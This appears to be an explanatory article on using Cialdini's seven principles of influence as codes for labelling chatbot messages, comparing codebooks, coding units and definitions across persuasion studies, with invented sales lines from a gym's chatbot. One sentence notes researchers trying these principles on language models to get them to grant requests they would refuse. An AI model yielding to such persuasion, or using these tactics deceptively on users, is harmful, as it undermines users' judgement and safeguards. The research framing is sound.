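# Cialdini's principles of influence as codes for chatbot persuasion

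## What are Cialdini's seven principles, and what is a code?

Cialdini's principles of influence are seven explanations of why people say yes to requests: reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof, authority, liking, scarcity and unity. Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist at Arizona State University, set out the first six in his 1984 book *Influence* and added unity in 2016. Salespeople and fundraisers have long used the list as a guide. Researchers who study chatbots (programs that hold a conversation in text, most of them now built on large language models) use the principles to label what a chatbot writes. They label a mention of an expert as authority, for example, a deadline as scarcity, and a compliment as liking. Each label is called a code, and assigning the labels is called coding.

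### Where the list comes from

Cialdini spent three years working among the kind of people who had been getting him to say yes all his life. In *The Power of Persuasion* (Stanford Social Innovation Review), he recalls enrolling under cover in sales training, where he learned to sell encyclopedias, cars and appliances. He also worked in a restaurant to see how servers earned bigger tips, and in a public relations firm, two advertising agencies and the fundraising departments of two charities. He noted hundreds of tactics and concluded that a few principles accounted for the great majority of them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Salesmen Warned of Long-Term Damage From Sleazy Sales Techniques* (1989), he wrote his book to put consumers on their guard, and five years after it came out he was lecturing to sales executives.

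In *The Business of Influence*, Rhoads and Cialdini use the term "compliance professionals" for people whose income depends on getting others to agree, such as salespeople, lobbyists and recruiters. The argument for studying them is that their methods undergo selection. Salespeople who don't drop failing methods go out of business, and those with effective methods keep them and teach them to trainees. Effective methods therefore accumulate, and a careful observer can infer from them what people base their decisions on.

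This is a good argument that the tactics work, but a weaker one for the list of principles. Selection favors tactics that make the sale without showing why they do, and Cialdini himself, in effect the first coder, grouped hundreds of them under six headings. Experiments support the grouping to some extent. Rhoads and Cialdini cite a 1995 study by Cody and colleagues in which department store clerks worked the principles into their sales talk, and each of the six significantly increased clothing purchases.

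Cialdini's list had six principles for three decades. Neuroscience Marketing's *What is Unity, Cialdini's 7th Principle?* reports that its writer asked Cialdini in 2014 whether he would add one or two, and he declined because the important techniques mostly fitted the original six. Two years later he added unity in a new book, *Pre-Suasion*. Dooley's *3 Surprising Takeaways From Robert Cialdini's 'Pre-Suasion'* called this perhaps the book's biggest surprise. The revised edition of *Influence*, published in May 2021, included a chapter on unity, which is 73 pages long according to ThinkAdvisor's *The 'Godfather of Influence' Has a New Way to Be More Persuasive* (2021). A coding scheme with six codes and one with seven can therefore both be faithful to Cialdini, depending on which book the researchers used.

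### Shortcuts, and the cues that set them off

The theory behind Cialdini's principles is largely about lack of time. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) write in *Social Influence* that people often have to understand, weigh and answer a request quickly, so they cannot decide in an entirely deliberate way. People instead rely on rules of thumb, which psychologists call heuristics, such as returning favours, believing experts and doing what similar people are doing.

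Cialdini does not regard these rules as defects. In *Turning Persuasion from an Art into a Science*, Cialdini (2008) argues that following them leads people to the right choice in the vast majority of cases, and that this makes them worth exploiting. When a rule usually works, people apply it without checking.

A cue triggers the rule, such as a named expert, a deadline, or a list of neighbours who have already donated. A cue is true if it matches the facts and false if it doesn't. Cialdini's example of a false cue is an American advertising campaign in which the actor Robert Young vouched for the health benefits of decaffeinated coffee. Young had no medical credentials, but he had played a doctor on television for years, and the campaign was very successful.

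Some cues fall between the two because they are accurate but have no bearing on the decision. In a 1955 experiment in Texas, a man crossed the street against the light, sometimes in a suit and tie and sometimes in work clothes, and far more pedestrians followed him when he wore the suit. How many more is unclear, because Cialdini's own retellings variously give three times as many, three and a half times as many, and "350 percent more". The man may well have been a person of some standing, but as Cialdini remarks, he knew no more about crossing the street than anyone else on the corner.

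### The seven in turn

**Reciprocity** rests on a norm that sociologists find in every society: repay what you have received. It covers concessions as well as gifts. In the classic experiment on concessions, published in 1975, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to chaperone a group of young offenders on a trip to the zoo, and 17% agreed. They first asked a second group to commit to two years of regular unpaid counselling, and everyone refused. When the researchers then conceded by asking only for the zoo trip, a technique called door-in-the-face, 50% agreed. In a third group, they only described the large request before making the small one, and 25% agreed, so hearing about a bigger favour does not account for most of the effect.

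The 1975 door-in-the-face result has been replicated, but the average effect across the whole literature is much smaller. Genschow, Westfal, Crusius and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Does Social Psychology Persist Over Half a Century?* and found compliance rates close to the originals. They approached 410 people on a campus in Cologne, compared with 72 in the original Arizona study, according to Genschow's summary for SPSP, *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?* In the meta-analysis *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy*, the correlation between using the technique and getting agreement is .14 over 89 comparisons, and .08 over the 53 comparisons that measured what people then did. A correlation of .14 is roughly the difference between 43 and 57 people in a hundred saying yes. On the same scale, the 1975 result is about .35, assuming groups of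 equal size. Psychologists also dispute the mechanism. Some credit guilt, or a sense that one ought to help, rather than the repayment of a concession.

**Commitment and consistency** is the wish to act in line with what one has already said or done. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put up a large safe-driving sign. Fewer than 20% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those the researchers had previously asked to display a small safe-driving sign. When the earlier request was on another topic or was for a petition signature, 47% agreed. These figures come from a post on Macmillan Learning's community site, according to which the 76% includes people who had refused the small sign, a detail textbooks tend to omit.

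Cialdini (2001) says in *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion* that commitments bind best when they are active, public and voluntary. He also tells of a restaurant owner whose receptionist stopped saying "Please call if you have to change your plans" and began asking "Will you please call if you have to change your plans?", then waited for an answer. No-shows fell from 30% to 10%. This is an anecdote, not an experiment, but if it is accurate, the only cue for someone coding the text would be the two added words, "Will you".

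**Social proof** (Cialdini has also called it social validation) means taking other people's behaviour as evidence of what is correct. In 1969, a man stood on a New York pavement and stared at an empty sky for a minute, and most passers-by ignored him. When he came back with four friends, a much larger share stopped and looked up, and larger groups nearly halted the foot traffic. People are also influenced by how similar the others are to them. In a lost-wallet experiment that Cialdini describes, New Yorkers were very likely to try to return a wallet if they learned that another New Yorker had tried, but a foreigner's attempt made no difference.

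With **authority**, people defer to those they take to be experts or legitimately in charge. In Stanley Milgram's famous experiments of the 1960s, a scientist in a white coat told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, and 65% obeyed. One variation is better evidence that authority was the cause. When the scientist ordered a stop and the supposed victim demanded to go on, no volunteer gave another shock. A 1966 hospital study is closer to the situation of a chatbot user, who has only words to go on. An unknown caller said he was a doctor and asked nurses for twice the maximum dose of a drug, and 95% were willing to give it. Later researchers found less compliance when they changed the request or used a drug the nurses knew, though Rhoads and Cialdini still call the remaining compliance dangerously high.

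**Liking** is the principle that people say yes to those they like. Much of it depends on looks or an existing friendship, which a chatbot lacks, but similarity and praise still work in text. In a 1994 experiment, charity collectors on a college campus more than doubled their donations by adding "I'm a student, too". In a 1978 study at the University of North Carolina, untrue compliments raised liking for the flatterer as much as accurate ones did.

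**Scarcity** makes things more attractive for two reasons. Rare things are often good, so people take rarity as a sign of quality. People also resent losing a freedom, so they want an option more when it is threatened. In a 1975 experiment, tasters given a jar with two cookies rated them as more desirable, and worth a higher price, than tasters given ten from the same box. The experiment measured ratings, not compliance with a request. For evidence of compliance, Cialdini cites a study by Amram Knishinsky, a beef importer who had his sales staff phone three random samples of customers. News of a coming shortage of Australian beef more than doubled orders compared with the standard pitch. When the staff added that the news came from exclusive sources, orders rose by over 600%. These effects are large, but they come from one company's customers and were reported in an unpublished dissertation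 by the company's owner.

**Unity** is the pull of a shared identity, the sense that the requester is one of us. The closest match in Cialdini's earlier writing is a study that he and Rhoads placed under reciprocity. Michael Morris, Joel Podolny and Sheira Ariel surveyed Citibank employees in four countries about helping a colleague who asks. Americans considered what the colleague had recently done for them, while Chinese employees considered whether the colleague had ties to their own unit, especially to someone senior in it. In a 2009 experiment, requesters who presented themselves as students of the same university got more agreement than requesters from a private business school, but the business school requesters also dressed more formally, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. "I'm a student, too" could clearly fit under unity as well as liking.

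None of these experiments involved a machine, but each principle can be expressed in writing. The lines below, invented for a chatbot on a gym's website, show roughly what a coder would look for.

| Principle | Typical cue | A line from the gym's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | A gift, favour or concession before the request | "I've made you a free training plan. Could you take a minute to look at our memberships?" |
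| Commitment and consistency | A reminder of what the person said or did | "You told me earlier that this is the year you get fit." |
| Social proof | What many people, or similar people, do | "Most beginners your age join after one trial class." |
| Authority | An expert, a credential, an institution | "Our physiotherapist, Dr Amin, recommends the full membership." |
| Liking | Praise, warmth, something in common | "You ask better questions than most people who write to us." |
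| Scarcity | A deadline, a limited number, exclusive news | "The joining fee goes back up at midnight." |
| Unity | A shared identity | "We're all Leeds people here, and we look after our own." |

### Saying yes is not the same as being convinced

All seven principles explain why people say yes to requests. Cialdini and Goldstein define compliance as acquiescence to a request, which may be explicit, as when a collector asks for money, or implicit, as when a political advertisement praises a candidate and never mentions voting. The definition doesn't require a change of belief, a point for which Cialdini quotes Samuel Butler's couplet: "He that complies against his will / Is of his own opinion still." In a 1971 experiment by Dennis Regan, a stooge named Joe gave some participants a bottle of cola and later asked everyone to buy raffle tickets. Among those who had received the cola, people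 who disliked Joe bought as many tickets as people who liked him.

Many studies of persuasive chatbots measure changes in belief. They ask participants how far they agree with a claim, have them discuss it with a chatbot, and ask again. A researcher who codes those conversations with Cialdini's principles assumes that the cues that get people to agree to a request also change their beliefs. Cialdini gives some evidence for this from authority and scarcity. He reports that a single *New York Times* story giving an expert's opinion was associated with a 2% shift in public opinion nationwide. After a county ban on phosphate detergents, shoppers in Miami rated the banned brands higher than shoppers in Tampa did on cleaning and even on ease of pouring. But those are only two of the seven principles, and the opinion figure is a correlation. For reciprocity, Regan's result points the other way,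 since Joe's gift increased ticket sales regardless of the buyers' opinion of him.

Researchers have also tried the same principles on language models, to see whether a model will grant a request it would otherwise refuse. This is a different question from how a chatbot's words affect a person.

### What a coder does

Coding is an old method for turning text into data that can be counted. It starts with transcripts of the conversations and a codebook, which defines each label, or code, and gives rules for when it applies. For scarcity, for example, a coder might include deadlines and limited numbers but leave out a plain statement of opening hours. A code that records the presence of a persuasion tactic is called a tactic code.

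Next the researchers choose a unit of coding, the stretch of text that receives a label. It may be a sentence, a message or a whole conversation, and the choice affects the results. Suppose a chatbot sends twenty messages in a conversation and one of them contains a deadline, which counts as scarcity. Scarcity then appears in 5% of the units if the researchers code by message and in 100% if they code by conversation. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so they can't be compared directly if one study reports the first and another reports the second.

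Most schemes of this sort record whether each tactic is present (1) or absent (0). Suppose a message contains the gym's lines about beginners, Dr Amin and the joining fee. If the unit is the sentence, each sentence gets a single code. If the unit is the message, the coder has to decide whether one message may carry several codes. Multi-label coding allows this, and the message becomes a row of seven digits, 0 0 1 1 0 1 0, in the order of the table. A scheme that allows only one label per unit forces the coder to pick the dominant tactic, and the other two are not recorded.

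The coder may be a person or a language model. Human coders usually train on the codebook and then label some of the same units independently. Researchers then check how closely the coders agree, often with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A language model used as a coder is called an LLM annotator. The researchers give it the codebook and a unit of text, and it returns the codes. It can label thousands of conversations in the time a person needs for a few dozen.

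A tactic code describes the text, no matter who assigns it. The coder can see that the gym's message contains a deadline, but the transcript doesn't show whether the reader felt hurried, and it usually doesn't show whether the fee really goes up at midnight. Some researchers therefore add a context code, a second label for facts about how the chatbot used the tactic: whether the cue is true, whether the user knew the chatbot was there to sell, and whether the user asked for the recommendation.

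Those facts matter because people who code persuasion generally want to know whether it was fair. Manipulation here means influence that works on a person in a wrongful way, though accounts differ on what makes it wrongful. Legitimate persuasion leaves a person able to judge the matter on relevant and true grounds. Cialdini thinks the principles are fine when used honestly, but a coder would label the gym's deadline "scarcity" whether or not it was real.

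## How does a principle become a rule for labelling a chatbot's message?

A principle of influence is a claim about a psychological process in the person being persuaded, but a coder sees only the text of the message. A coding rule therefore has to name something in the text as a proxy for that process, and the obvious candidate is the cue that is supposed to trigger it.

A cue should count only when it supports a request, since the principles are about requests. If a user asks who works at the gym and the chatbot answers that Dr Amin is the physiotherapist, the reply names an expert but doesn't use her standing. In "Dr Amin recommends the full membership", the same name is a cue for authority. The coder therefore checks that the cue is present and that the chatbot uses it to support a request or recommendation. The second check takes judgement because requests can be implicit.

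Exclusions matter a great deal in a codebook for chatbots because chatbots routinely thank people, help them for free and mention sources. Without exclusions, most of this behaviour would be labelled as liking, reciprocity and authority.

### Words, intentions and effects

Published definitions differ in what a coder has to judge, sometimes within a single list. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to argue for conviction in old London criminal cases and had another model label the arguments with a list of 42 strategies. They define expert endorsement as citing domain experts in support of a claim, which a coder can check by reading the argument. They define a favor as something done for a person in the hope of a return, which depends on the speaker's intention. They define time pressure as limiting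 the time for a decision and thereby pressuring someone to choose, which depends partly on the effect on the reader.

Intentions are especially hard to judge with chatbots. A salesperson who hands over a free sample presumably hopes for a sale, but coders can't use a codebook to settle whether a language model hopes for anything. The gym has a clear motive, but the coder usually hasn't seen the instructions it gave its chatbot.

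Even so, the scheme that follows Cialdini most directly is all about intentions. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PersuasiveToM*, built a benchmark to test whether language models can work out what the people in a persuasive dialogue want, believe and intend. They took six of Cialdini's principles, leaving out unity, and rewrote each one as something the persuader is trying to do:

| Principle | The persuader's intention, according to Yu and colleagues |
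|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Make the other person feel accepted through concessions, promises or benefits |
| Commitment and consistency | Encourage the other person to take a first step and be consistent |
| Consensus (social proof) | Refer to what other people do, or have bought or done |
| Authority | Demonstrate expertise and show authority |
| Liking | Praise the other person or find something in common |
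| Scarcity | Make an experience or object feel unique or scarce |

The dialogues came from DailyPersuasion, a dataset that Jin and colleagues published in 2024. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of persuasive dialogues that a language model wrote on the basis of Cialdini's principles, so no coder had to find the principles in the text afterwards. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (Nozue, Nakano and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 13,000 scenarios in 35 domains, with about six dialogues for each scenario. Every message from the persuader comes with a short note of its strategy, such as "Emphasize rarity". The other person starts out unwilling and always ends up agreeing, or at least considering the proposal. The dialogues can show how a principle might sound in a conversation about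 a weekend trip, but not how real people respond.

Labels taken from the writer's recorded plan still involve some guesswork, because a model may not carry out the plan or may do other things as well. Contro and colleagues had models write conversations in which a chatbot used one named manipulation tactic, then asked people which tactics they saw. People recognised the intended tactic in 61% to 92% of the conversations, depending on the tactic, and often saw others that the prompt hadn't asked for.

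Yu and colleagues needed a single principle for each message, so they coded the dialogues. Three graduate students labelled 25 dialogues from a sample of 525, and DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then labelled the rest using each message and its strategy note. On a check of 100 dialogues, Yu and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa, but for more than two coders) of .78.

In the test, eight language models and three computer science students read a message and the dialogue so far, without the strategy note, and picked one of the six intentions. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. The students' majority vote matched the answer key 78% of the time. Without step-by-step prompting, the models scored between 40% and 46%, with GPT-4o highest. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models lack a grasp of persuasion theory. All of the models are from 2024 or earlier,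 so newer ones may well do better. Most of the models chose reciprocity too often, which Yu and colleagues attribute to training that rewards politeness and safety.

The wording of the definitions may be a simpler explanation. Almost anything good about an offer can be called a "benefit". In the paper's example of a typical GPT-4o error, Bob tries to persuade someone to choose Bali over Paris by describing white-water rafting, volcanoes, hidden waterfalls and unforgettable memories. GPT-4o chose reciprocity, but the correct label in the answer key is scarcity. Neither fits Cialdini's account, because Bob has given nothing and nothing is running out, but there was no option for "none of these". The definitions allow both labels, since the rafting can count as a benefit (reciprocity) or a unique experience (scarcity).

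Another dialogue in the paper applies authority just as loosely. Bob, now selling a botanical garden tour, mentions the garden's rich history and expert guides, and the key labels this authority. But Bob presents the guides' knowledge as an attraction of the tour, not as a reason to believe him. An appendix to the paper describes reciprocity as Cialdini would, as a gift or favour that creates an obligation to return it, but the coded intention leaves out the obligation.

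### A rule for each principle

The rules below put the cue in the definition and tie it to a request. The lines are invented for the gym's chatbot.

| Code | Apply it when the chatbot | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | gives or concedes something first, with no strings attached, and then makes a request | "I've sent you a free stretching plan. Would you book a tour while you're here?" | "Join today and the kit bag is free." (This is a trade, since the bag depends on joining.) |
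| Commitment and consistency | cites the user's earlier words or actions as a reason to agree, or follows a small yes with a bigger request | "You've kept your training log for a month. Ready for the annual plan?" | "You said mornings suit you, so here are the morning classes." (The chatbot uses the information to answer a question.) |
| Social proof | gives the choices of other people, one or many, as a reason to agree | "Nine in ten new members pick the annual plan, so shall I set that up?" | "Most adults get back pain at some point." (A condition, which nobody chose.) |
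| Authority | gives the standing of a person, an institution or itself as a reason to agree | "Our head coach trained Olympic rowers, and she'd put you on the annual plan." | "Our head coach is Maya, and she's in on Tuesdays." |
| Liking | praises the user, or claims a taste or experience in common, on the way to a request | "You've got a real eye for a good programme. Shall I reserve this one?" | "Your squat looks sound, but keep your heels down." (Feedback that the user asked for.) |
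| Scarcity | presents an option as limited in number, time or access | "Two places are left on Tuesday. Shall I book you in?" | "No other gym in town has a climbing wall." (Unusual, but not running out.) |
| Unity | names a group that the user and the requester both belong to, as a reason to agree | "You're a nurse, and nurses founded this gym. Come and train with your own." | "We open at six and we'll hold your place." ("We" is the company.) |

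A codebook in this state isn't ready to use. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) coded conversations in which one online worker tried to get another to donate to the charity Save the Children. They drafted their rules from persuasion theory and a look at ten conversations. Four research assistants then coded ten conversations separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules, then did two more rounds on five further conversations. Most of their disagreements were probably like those that follow, where a rule looks clear until someone has to apply it to a particular sentence.

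PersuasiveToM's wording for scarcity is "unique or scarce", which is why the climbing wall is in the table. Every product is unique in some respect, so a code that counts uniqueness ends up recording praise for the product. Wei and colleagues split the principle into two codes, supply scarcity and time pressure. Nozue and colleagues do the same, but their definition of scarcity already includes limited time, so a midnight deadline fits both of their codes. To compare these counts with a count of Cialdini's scarcity, a researcher has to merge the two codes and count a message that carries both only once.

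It is difficult to decide how many other people a message must mention to count as social proof. Wei and colleagues require a majority and code one person's testimony separately, as a non-expert testimonial. Yu and colleagues include other people's success stories and positive reviews. "Sam from Headingley joined in May and hasn't looked back" is therefore social proof under Yu and colleagues' definition but a non-expert testimonial under Wei and colleagues'. The rule in the table lets a single person count because of Cialdini's lost-wallet experiment, where hearing about one other New Yorker was enough. Wei and colleagues' definition also assumes that what the majority does is accurate and beneficial, which the coder can't check from the transcript.

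Coders tend to apply the authority code too broadly. Wang and colleagues have a "credibility appeal", which covers credentials and an organisation's achievements, and in their sample conversation the coders applied it to a link to the charity's website and to the sentence "They help children all around the world." Both tell the listener about the charity without relying on anyone's standing, except perhaps the charity's own, so a coder following the rule in the table would leave them out. A message that reports a finding and names the institute behind it is harder to code, because the reader could be weighing the finding or deferring to the name. Often the sentence invites both, and this is one of several places where codes overlap. For chatbots, it also matters whether the speaker can be its own authority. "I've compared thousands of training plans" demonstrates expertise, in the words of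 Yu and colleagues, but it doesn't cite an expert, as Wei and colleagues require. The table includes it because a user who takes the chatbot for an expert may defer to it as readily as to Dr Amin.

A compliment counts as liking only when it is linked to a request. Chatbots also compliment people without selling or requesting anything, and the rule excludes those compliments. This suits a study of compliance, but a researcher studying flattery itself needs another code.

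Unity has the thinnest precedent. Yu and colleagues leave it out, and it isn't among the 31 strategies of Nozue and colleagues. The nearest thing in the list by Wei and colleagues is alliance building, which mentions a sense of community that comes from words like "we" and "us". Pronouns are a poor cue, because companies call themselves "we" in every other sentence. The table asks for a named group that the user belongs to. (Whether a chatbot can belong to a group of nurses is a question about truth, and a context code can record the answer.)

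The published rules for commitment each cover part of the principle. Nozue and colleagues define consistency as framing a request to fit the person's past choices or stated values. Wei and colleagues have a code for getting someone to state or write down a commitment in public, which a later request can then refer to. Both papers separately list foot-in-the-door, the technique of starting with a small request and moving on to a larger one, as Freedman and Fraser did with their road signs. These codes all belong to Cialdini's commitment principle, but a coder needs different amounts of text to apply them.

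### How much text does a code need?

A coder can label "Our head coach trained Olympic rowers, and she'd put you on the annual plan" as an appeal to authority without seeing the rest of the conversation. The coder needs the earlier messages to label "Would you book a tour while you're here?", which is part of a reciprocity tactic if the chatbot has already given the user a free stretching plan and a plain question if it hasn't.

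Like authority, social proof and scarcity can be identified from a single sentence or message, and the same is mostly true of liking and unity. Reciprocity requires a favour and a later request, which may be in the same message or ten messages apart. Its door-in-the-face version requires a large request, a refusal and then a smaller request, while foot-in-the-door requires a small request, an agreement and then a larger request. The refusal or agreement comes from the user, so a coder who reads only the chatbot's messages can't apply either rule.

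Researchers have often labelled shorter units such as sentences, with good reason. Wang and colleagues collected 1,017 donation conversations and coded 300 of them by sentence, because half of the messages contained more than two sentences with different meanings, which a single label would have blurred together. But they define foot-in-the-door as a sequence in which the persuader asks for a small donation and raises the amount once the other person shows an intention to give. Neither of their two example sentences for the code, that even a small help is a lot and that a dollar a day can feed a child for a month, contains this sequence.

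In the paper's sample conversation, the persuader asks the other worker to give "some small percentage" of the pay for the task. The other worker offers to match whatever the persuader gives. The persuader then brings up the full 30 cents, and soon afterwards proposes that they both donate the whole reward, which they do. This looks like a foot-in-the-door sequence, but the coders, who had to label sentences, coded its steps as proposing a donation, leading by example and confirming a donation. They applied the foot-in-the-door code to a remark in between, that a small amount of money can mean a lot to people in poor countries. In practice, the code seems to have recorded talk about small sums. It also appeared fairly evenly throughout the conversations, though an opening move would normally come early.

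The same thing happened seven years later with labels that agents gave their own messages. Nozue and colleagues built donation agents that first name a strategy from a list and then write the message. They define foot-in-the-door as starting with a small, easy request and progressively increasing it. In one printed dialogue, the agent names foot-in-the-door and asks the user to start with $1. The user, who hasn't agreed to anything so far, declines. The agent's next message asks about the same dollar, and no larger request follows.

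In these experiments the dialogue ended as soon as the simulated user clearly agreed to donate, and $1 counted as much as $100, so an agent could hardly have followed a small donation request with a larger one after the user said yes. Yet the two agents with the longer strategy list labelled 24% of their messages foot-in-the-door. That figure is a fair count of how often the agents thought they should try a modest request, but it is little evidence about the tactic that Freedman and Fraser tested. Nozue and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated strategies in isolation within single turns and did not look at combinations, such as a large request followed by a concession.

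Raters who code a whole conversation can catch tactics that span several messages. In ChatbotManip, human raters read a complete conversation and marked, on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", whether the chatbot had used each of seven manipulation tactics, including "peer pressure" and "reciprocity pressure". A rater can notice that a favour in the second message had its effect in the ninth, but the rating doesn't record where either occurred. A score of five might also mean either a little pressure that the rater was sure of or a lot that she was unsure of.

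Longer conversations also collect more codes because they contain more messages. Wei and colleagues count the share of dialogues in which a strategy appears at least once, and in their main setting each dialogue contains three messages from the model under study. If a tactic appears in a share p of messages, and messages are independent of one another, it appears in a share 1 − (1 − p)^n of n-message conversations. A tactic in 30% of messages would therefore appear in 66% of three-message conversations and 97% of ten-message ones. Real messages aren't independent, since a chatbot that has flattered once will probably do it again, so the share rises more slowly than this, but it still rises. One chatbot can therefore look more manipulative than another just because its users stayed longer.

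Coders can label one message at a time and still catch sequences if they may also read the earlier messages. Yu and colleagues always ask about one message but also show the coder the dialogue history. The rule can then place the code for a sequence on the message that completes it.

### One conversation, coded four ways

Suppose the gym's chatbot opens by asking a visitor to sign a pledge to exercise every day in June, which costs nothing. In the second turn, he signs. In the third, the chatbot thanks him, mentions that most people who signed come to the gym three times a week, and suggests that he do the same. In the fourth, he asks about prices. In the fifth, the chatbot replies that a class costs £12 and a month of unlimited classes £35, and asks whether it should start a monthly membership today. In the sixth, he agrees.

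The chatbot wrote turns one, three and five, so those can receive codes. Here is what four reasonable procedures would record:

| Procedure | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Commitment found in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message alone, with a strict rule that needs the whole sequence or a reminder | none | social proof | none | 0 of 3 messages |
| Message alone, with a loose rule under which any small request counts | commitment | social proof | none | 1 of 3 messages |
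| Message with the earlier turns in view | none | social proof | commitment | 1 of 3 messages |
| Whole conversation as one unit | (one label for all) | (one label for all) | (one label for all) | 1 of 1 conversations |

The code for the whole conversation, written as seven digits in the usual order, is 0 1 1 0 0 0 0. The first procedure never produces a 1 in the second position.

The two middle procedures give the same rate, one message in three, but they count different messages. Two research teams could therefore publish matching percentages while coding two of the three messages differently. The rates would differ if the visitor had refused the pledge. Turn one would still be coded as commitment under the loose rule, even though he had committed himself to nothing, but no message would be under the procedure that looks at earlier turns. If the chatbot had instead added in turn five that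 he did promise to exercise every day, that message would count as commitment even under the strict rule for single messages, because its own text would mention the promise.

If Freedman and Fraser's result carries over to chatbots, the foot-in-the-door tactic can work without the chatbot reminding the user of the earlier, smaller request. A coder who saw only the researchers' request for the large sign would have found nothing to label.

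A coder who reads the conversation history could find foot-in-the-door in nearly every sales conversation, because nearly all of them move from small steps to larger ones. A user asks for the timetable, then about parking, and eventually the chatbot offers a membership. The rule should therefore count a small step only if the chatbot asked for it and the user agreed, which excludes a timetable the user requested. The later request should also be clearly larger. It is less certain whether the two requests must be about the same topic. Freedman and Fraser got more agreement even when the small request was on another topic, so requiring the same topic would miss cases that probably work. Dropping that requirement would produce more false alarms.

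### Two meanings of "reciprocity"

The name of a code can mislead even when the unit is fixed and the rule is written down. In the list by Wei and colleagues, "Reciprocity" means adapting to the other person's arguments or way of speaking, sometimes by mimicking and restating what they said. The next entry, "Compensation", means doing the opposite, such as answering gloom with cheerfulness. The pair seems to come from the study of conversation, where to reciprocate is to match the other speaker. Cialdini's sense of reciprocity, repaying a gift, appears under "Favor".

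Wei and colleagues took their list from a 2024 taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues and describe changing only its harmful strategies, so the definition may well be older than their paper. Also in 2026, Nozue and colleagues published a list in which "Reciprocity" means offering something first, such as a free trial, to create a sense of obligation or goodwill. They cite Cialdini for it. They drew up the list with the help of language models, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, yet it is closer to Cialdini than some other lists are.

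Applied to three invented lines from the gym's chatbot, the definitions give these results:

| Line | Cialdini's sense | Nozue and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're right, mornings are hopeless with two children. Shall I find you an evening plan?" | no | no (it fits their "mutual concession") | yes | probably |
| "Here's a free week's pass. Could you answer a short survey?" | yes | yes | no (it is a "favor") | yes |
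| "The membership includes the sauna." | no | no | no | probably |

The two definitions would give very different counts of reciprocity. Chatbots often restate what users have told them, but a chatbot that collects for charity has little to give away. Nozue and colleagues' agents chose reciprocity for at most 0.5% of their messages. Someone who coded the same dialogues with Wei and colleagues' definition might find it in a large share of them, and a reader comparing the two figures would think the studies had conflicting findings about the chatbots.

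Adding a definition can change the results even when the name of a strategy stays the same. Nozue and colleagues ran two versions of their agent on GPT-4o, one given only the names of the strategies and the other given the names with short descriptions. In the Japanese dialogues, the agent with names alone used social proof in 5.4% of its messages, and the agent with descriptions used it in 0.4%. With descriptions, questions about the user's own past experience fell from 17% to zero, and questions about whether the user knew the charity rose from zero to 17%. These agents were choosing what to write, which is a different task from labelling someone else's text. But an LLM annotator given only the names of the seven principles also has to supply the definitions itself, and the researchers can't look up which ones it used.

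## Do the seven codes cover everything, and can they be told apart?

A category scheme is easiest to use when every case fits exactly one category. Even with a careful rule for each principle, some persuasive messages fit none of the seven codes, and others fit two or three.

### Appeals that fit no principle

Some researchers assume that Cialdini's principles cover everything. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind What You Ask For*, credit him with the view that all influence attempts fall under one of six principles. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024), a paper on online fraud, makes a similar claim. Cialdini himself claimed only that the principles covered the great majority of the tactics he had seen, and his later addition of a seventh, unity, is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first six covered everything.

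The six codes weren't enough for the chatbot study. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues asked twelve language models to change someone's mind on topics such as the death penalty and climate change. Some prompts called for rational arguments and others for emotional ones, neither of which is a principle of influence. Four researchers coded a sample of 517 replies for the six principles. To measure how rational or emotional the replies were, the team used a program that counts words in psychological categories. The emotional replies scored higher than the rational ones on nearly every indicator of rational persuasion, so the program probably wasn't measuring the quality of the reasoning.

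Four of the same authors also helped draw up a much broader scheme, the Social Influence Technique Taxonomy (SITT). For *Unraveling SITT* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025), nine expert judges sorted 58 techniques, most of them from a published review of compliance research, into nine categories. Five of the categories correspond to Cialdini's principles: social norms, reciprocity, liking, authority and consistency. The other four are appeals to a person's self-image, changes of context, biased presentation of information, and appeals to emotion. Scarcity is only one technique within the context category. With scarcity included, 24 of the 58 techniques belong to Cialdini's principles.

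A chatbot could easily use other persuasion techniques that none of the seven codes cover. "The muscle you lose in your forties is very hard to get back" appeals to fear. "Your kids would love a dad who can keep up with them" appeals to guilt. Telling a runner that he has a 90% chance of getting through the year uninjured, rather than a 10% chance of injury, is framing. SITT's annotators found an appeal to emotion in almost 77% of their 746 dialogues, more than any other category. That figure is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, though, because 488 of the dialogues came from a dataset of mental manipulation.

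*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a similar proportion by identifying tactics before matching them to theories. The team collected 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed, in 51 languages, and had GPT-4o name up to five persuasion tactics in each, without a list to choose from. Two researchers consolidated the resulting names, about 28,000 different ones, into 48 strategies. The team then placed 21 of these under Cialdini's principles, 12 under hiding, manipulating or fabricating information, and four under emotion, and left 11 unassigned.

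Both schemes therefore put more than half of their techniques outside the principles. The exact proportions mean little, because they depend on how finely each team divided its techniques (SITT has fifteen for emotion and one for authority). A count of techniques also doesn't show how often people use them. Authority and emotional appeals each appeared in about 65% of the claims in the misinformation study.

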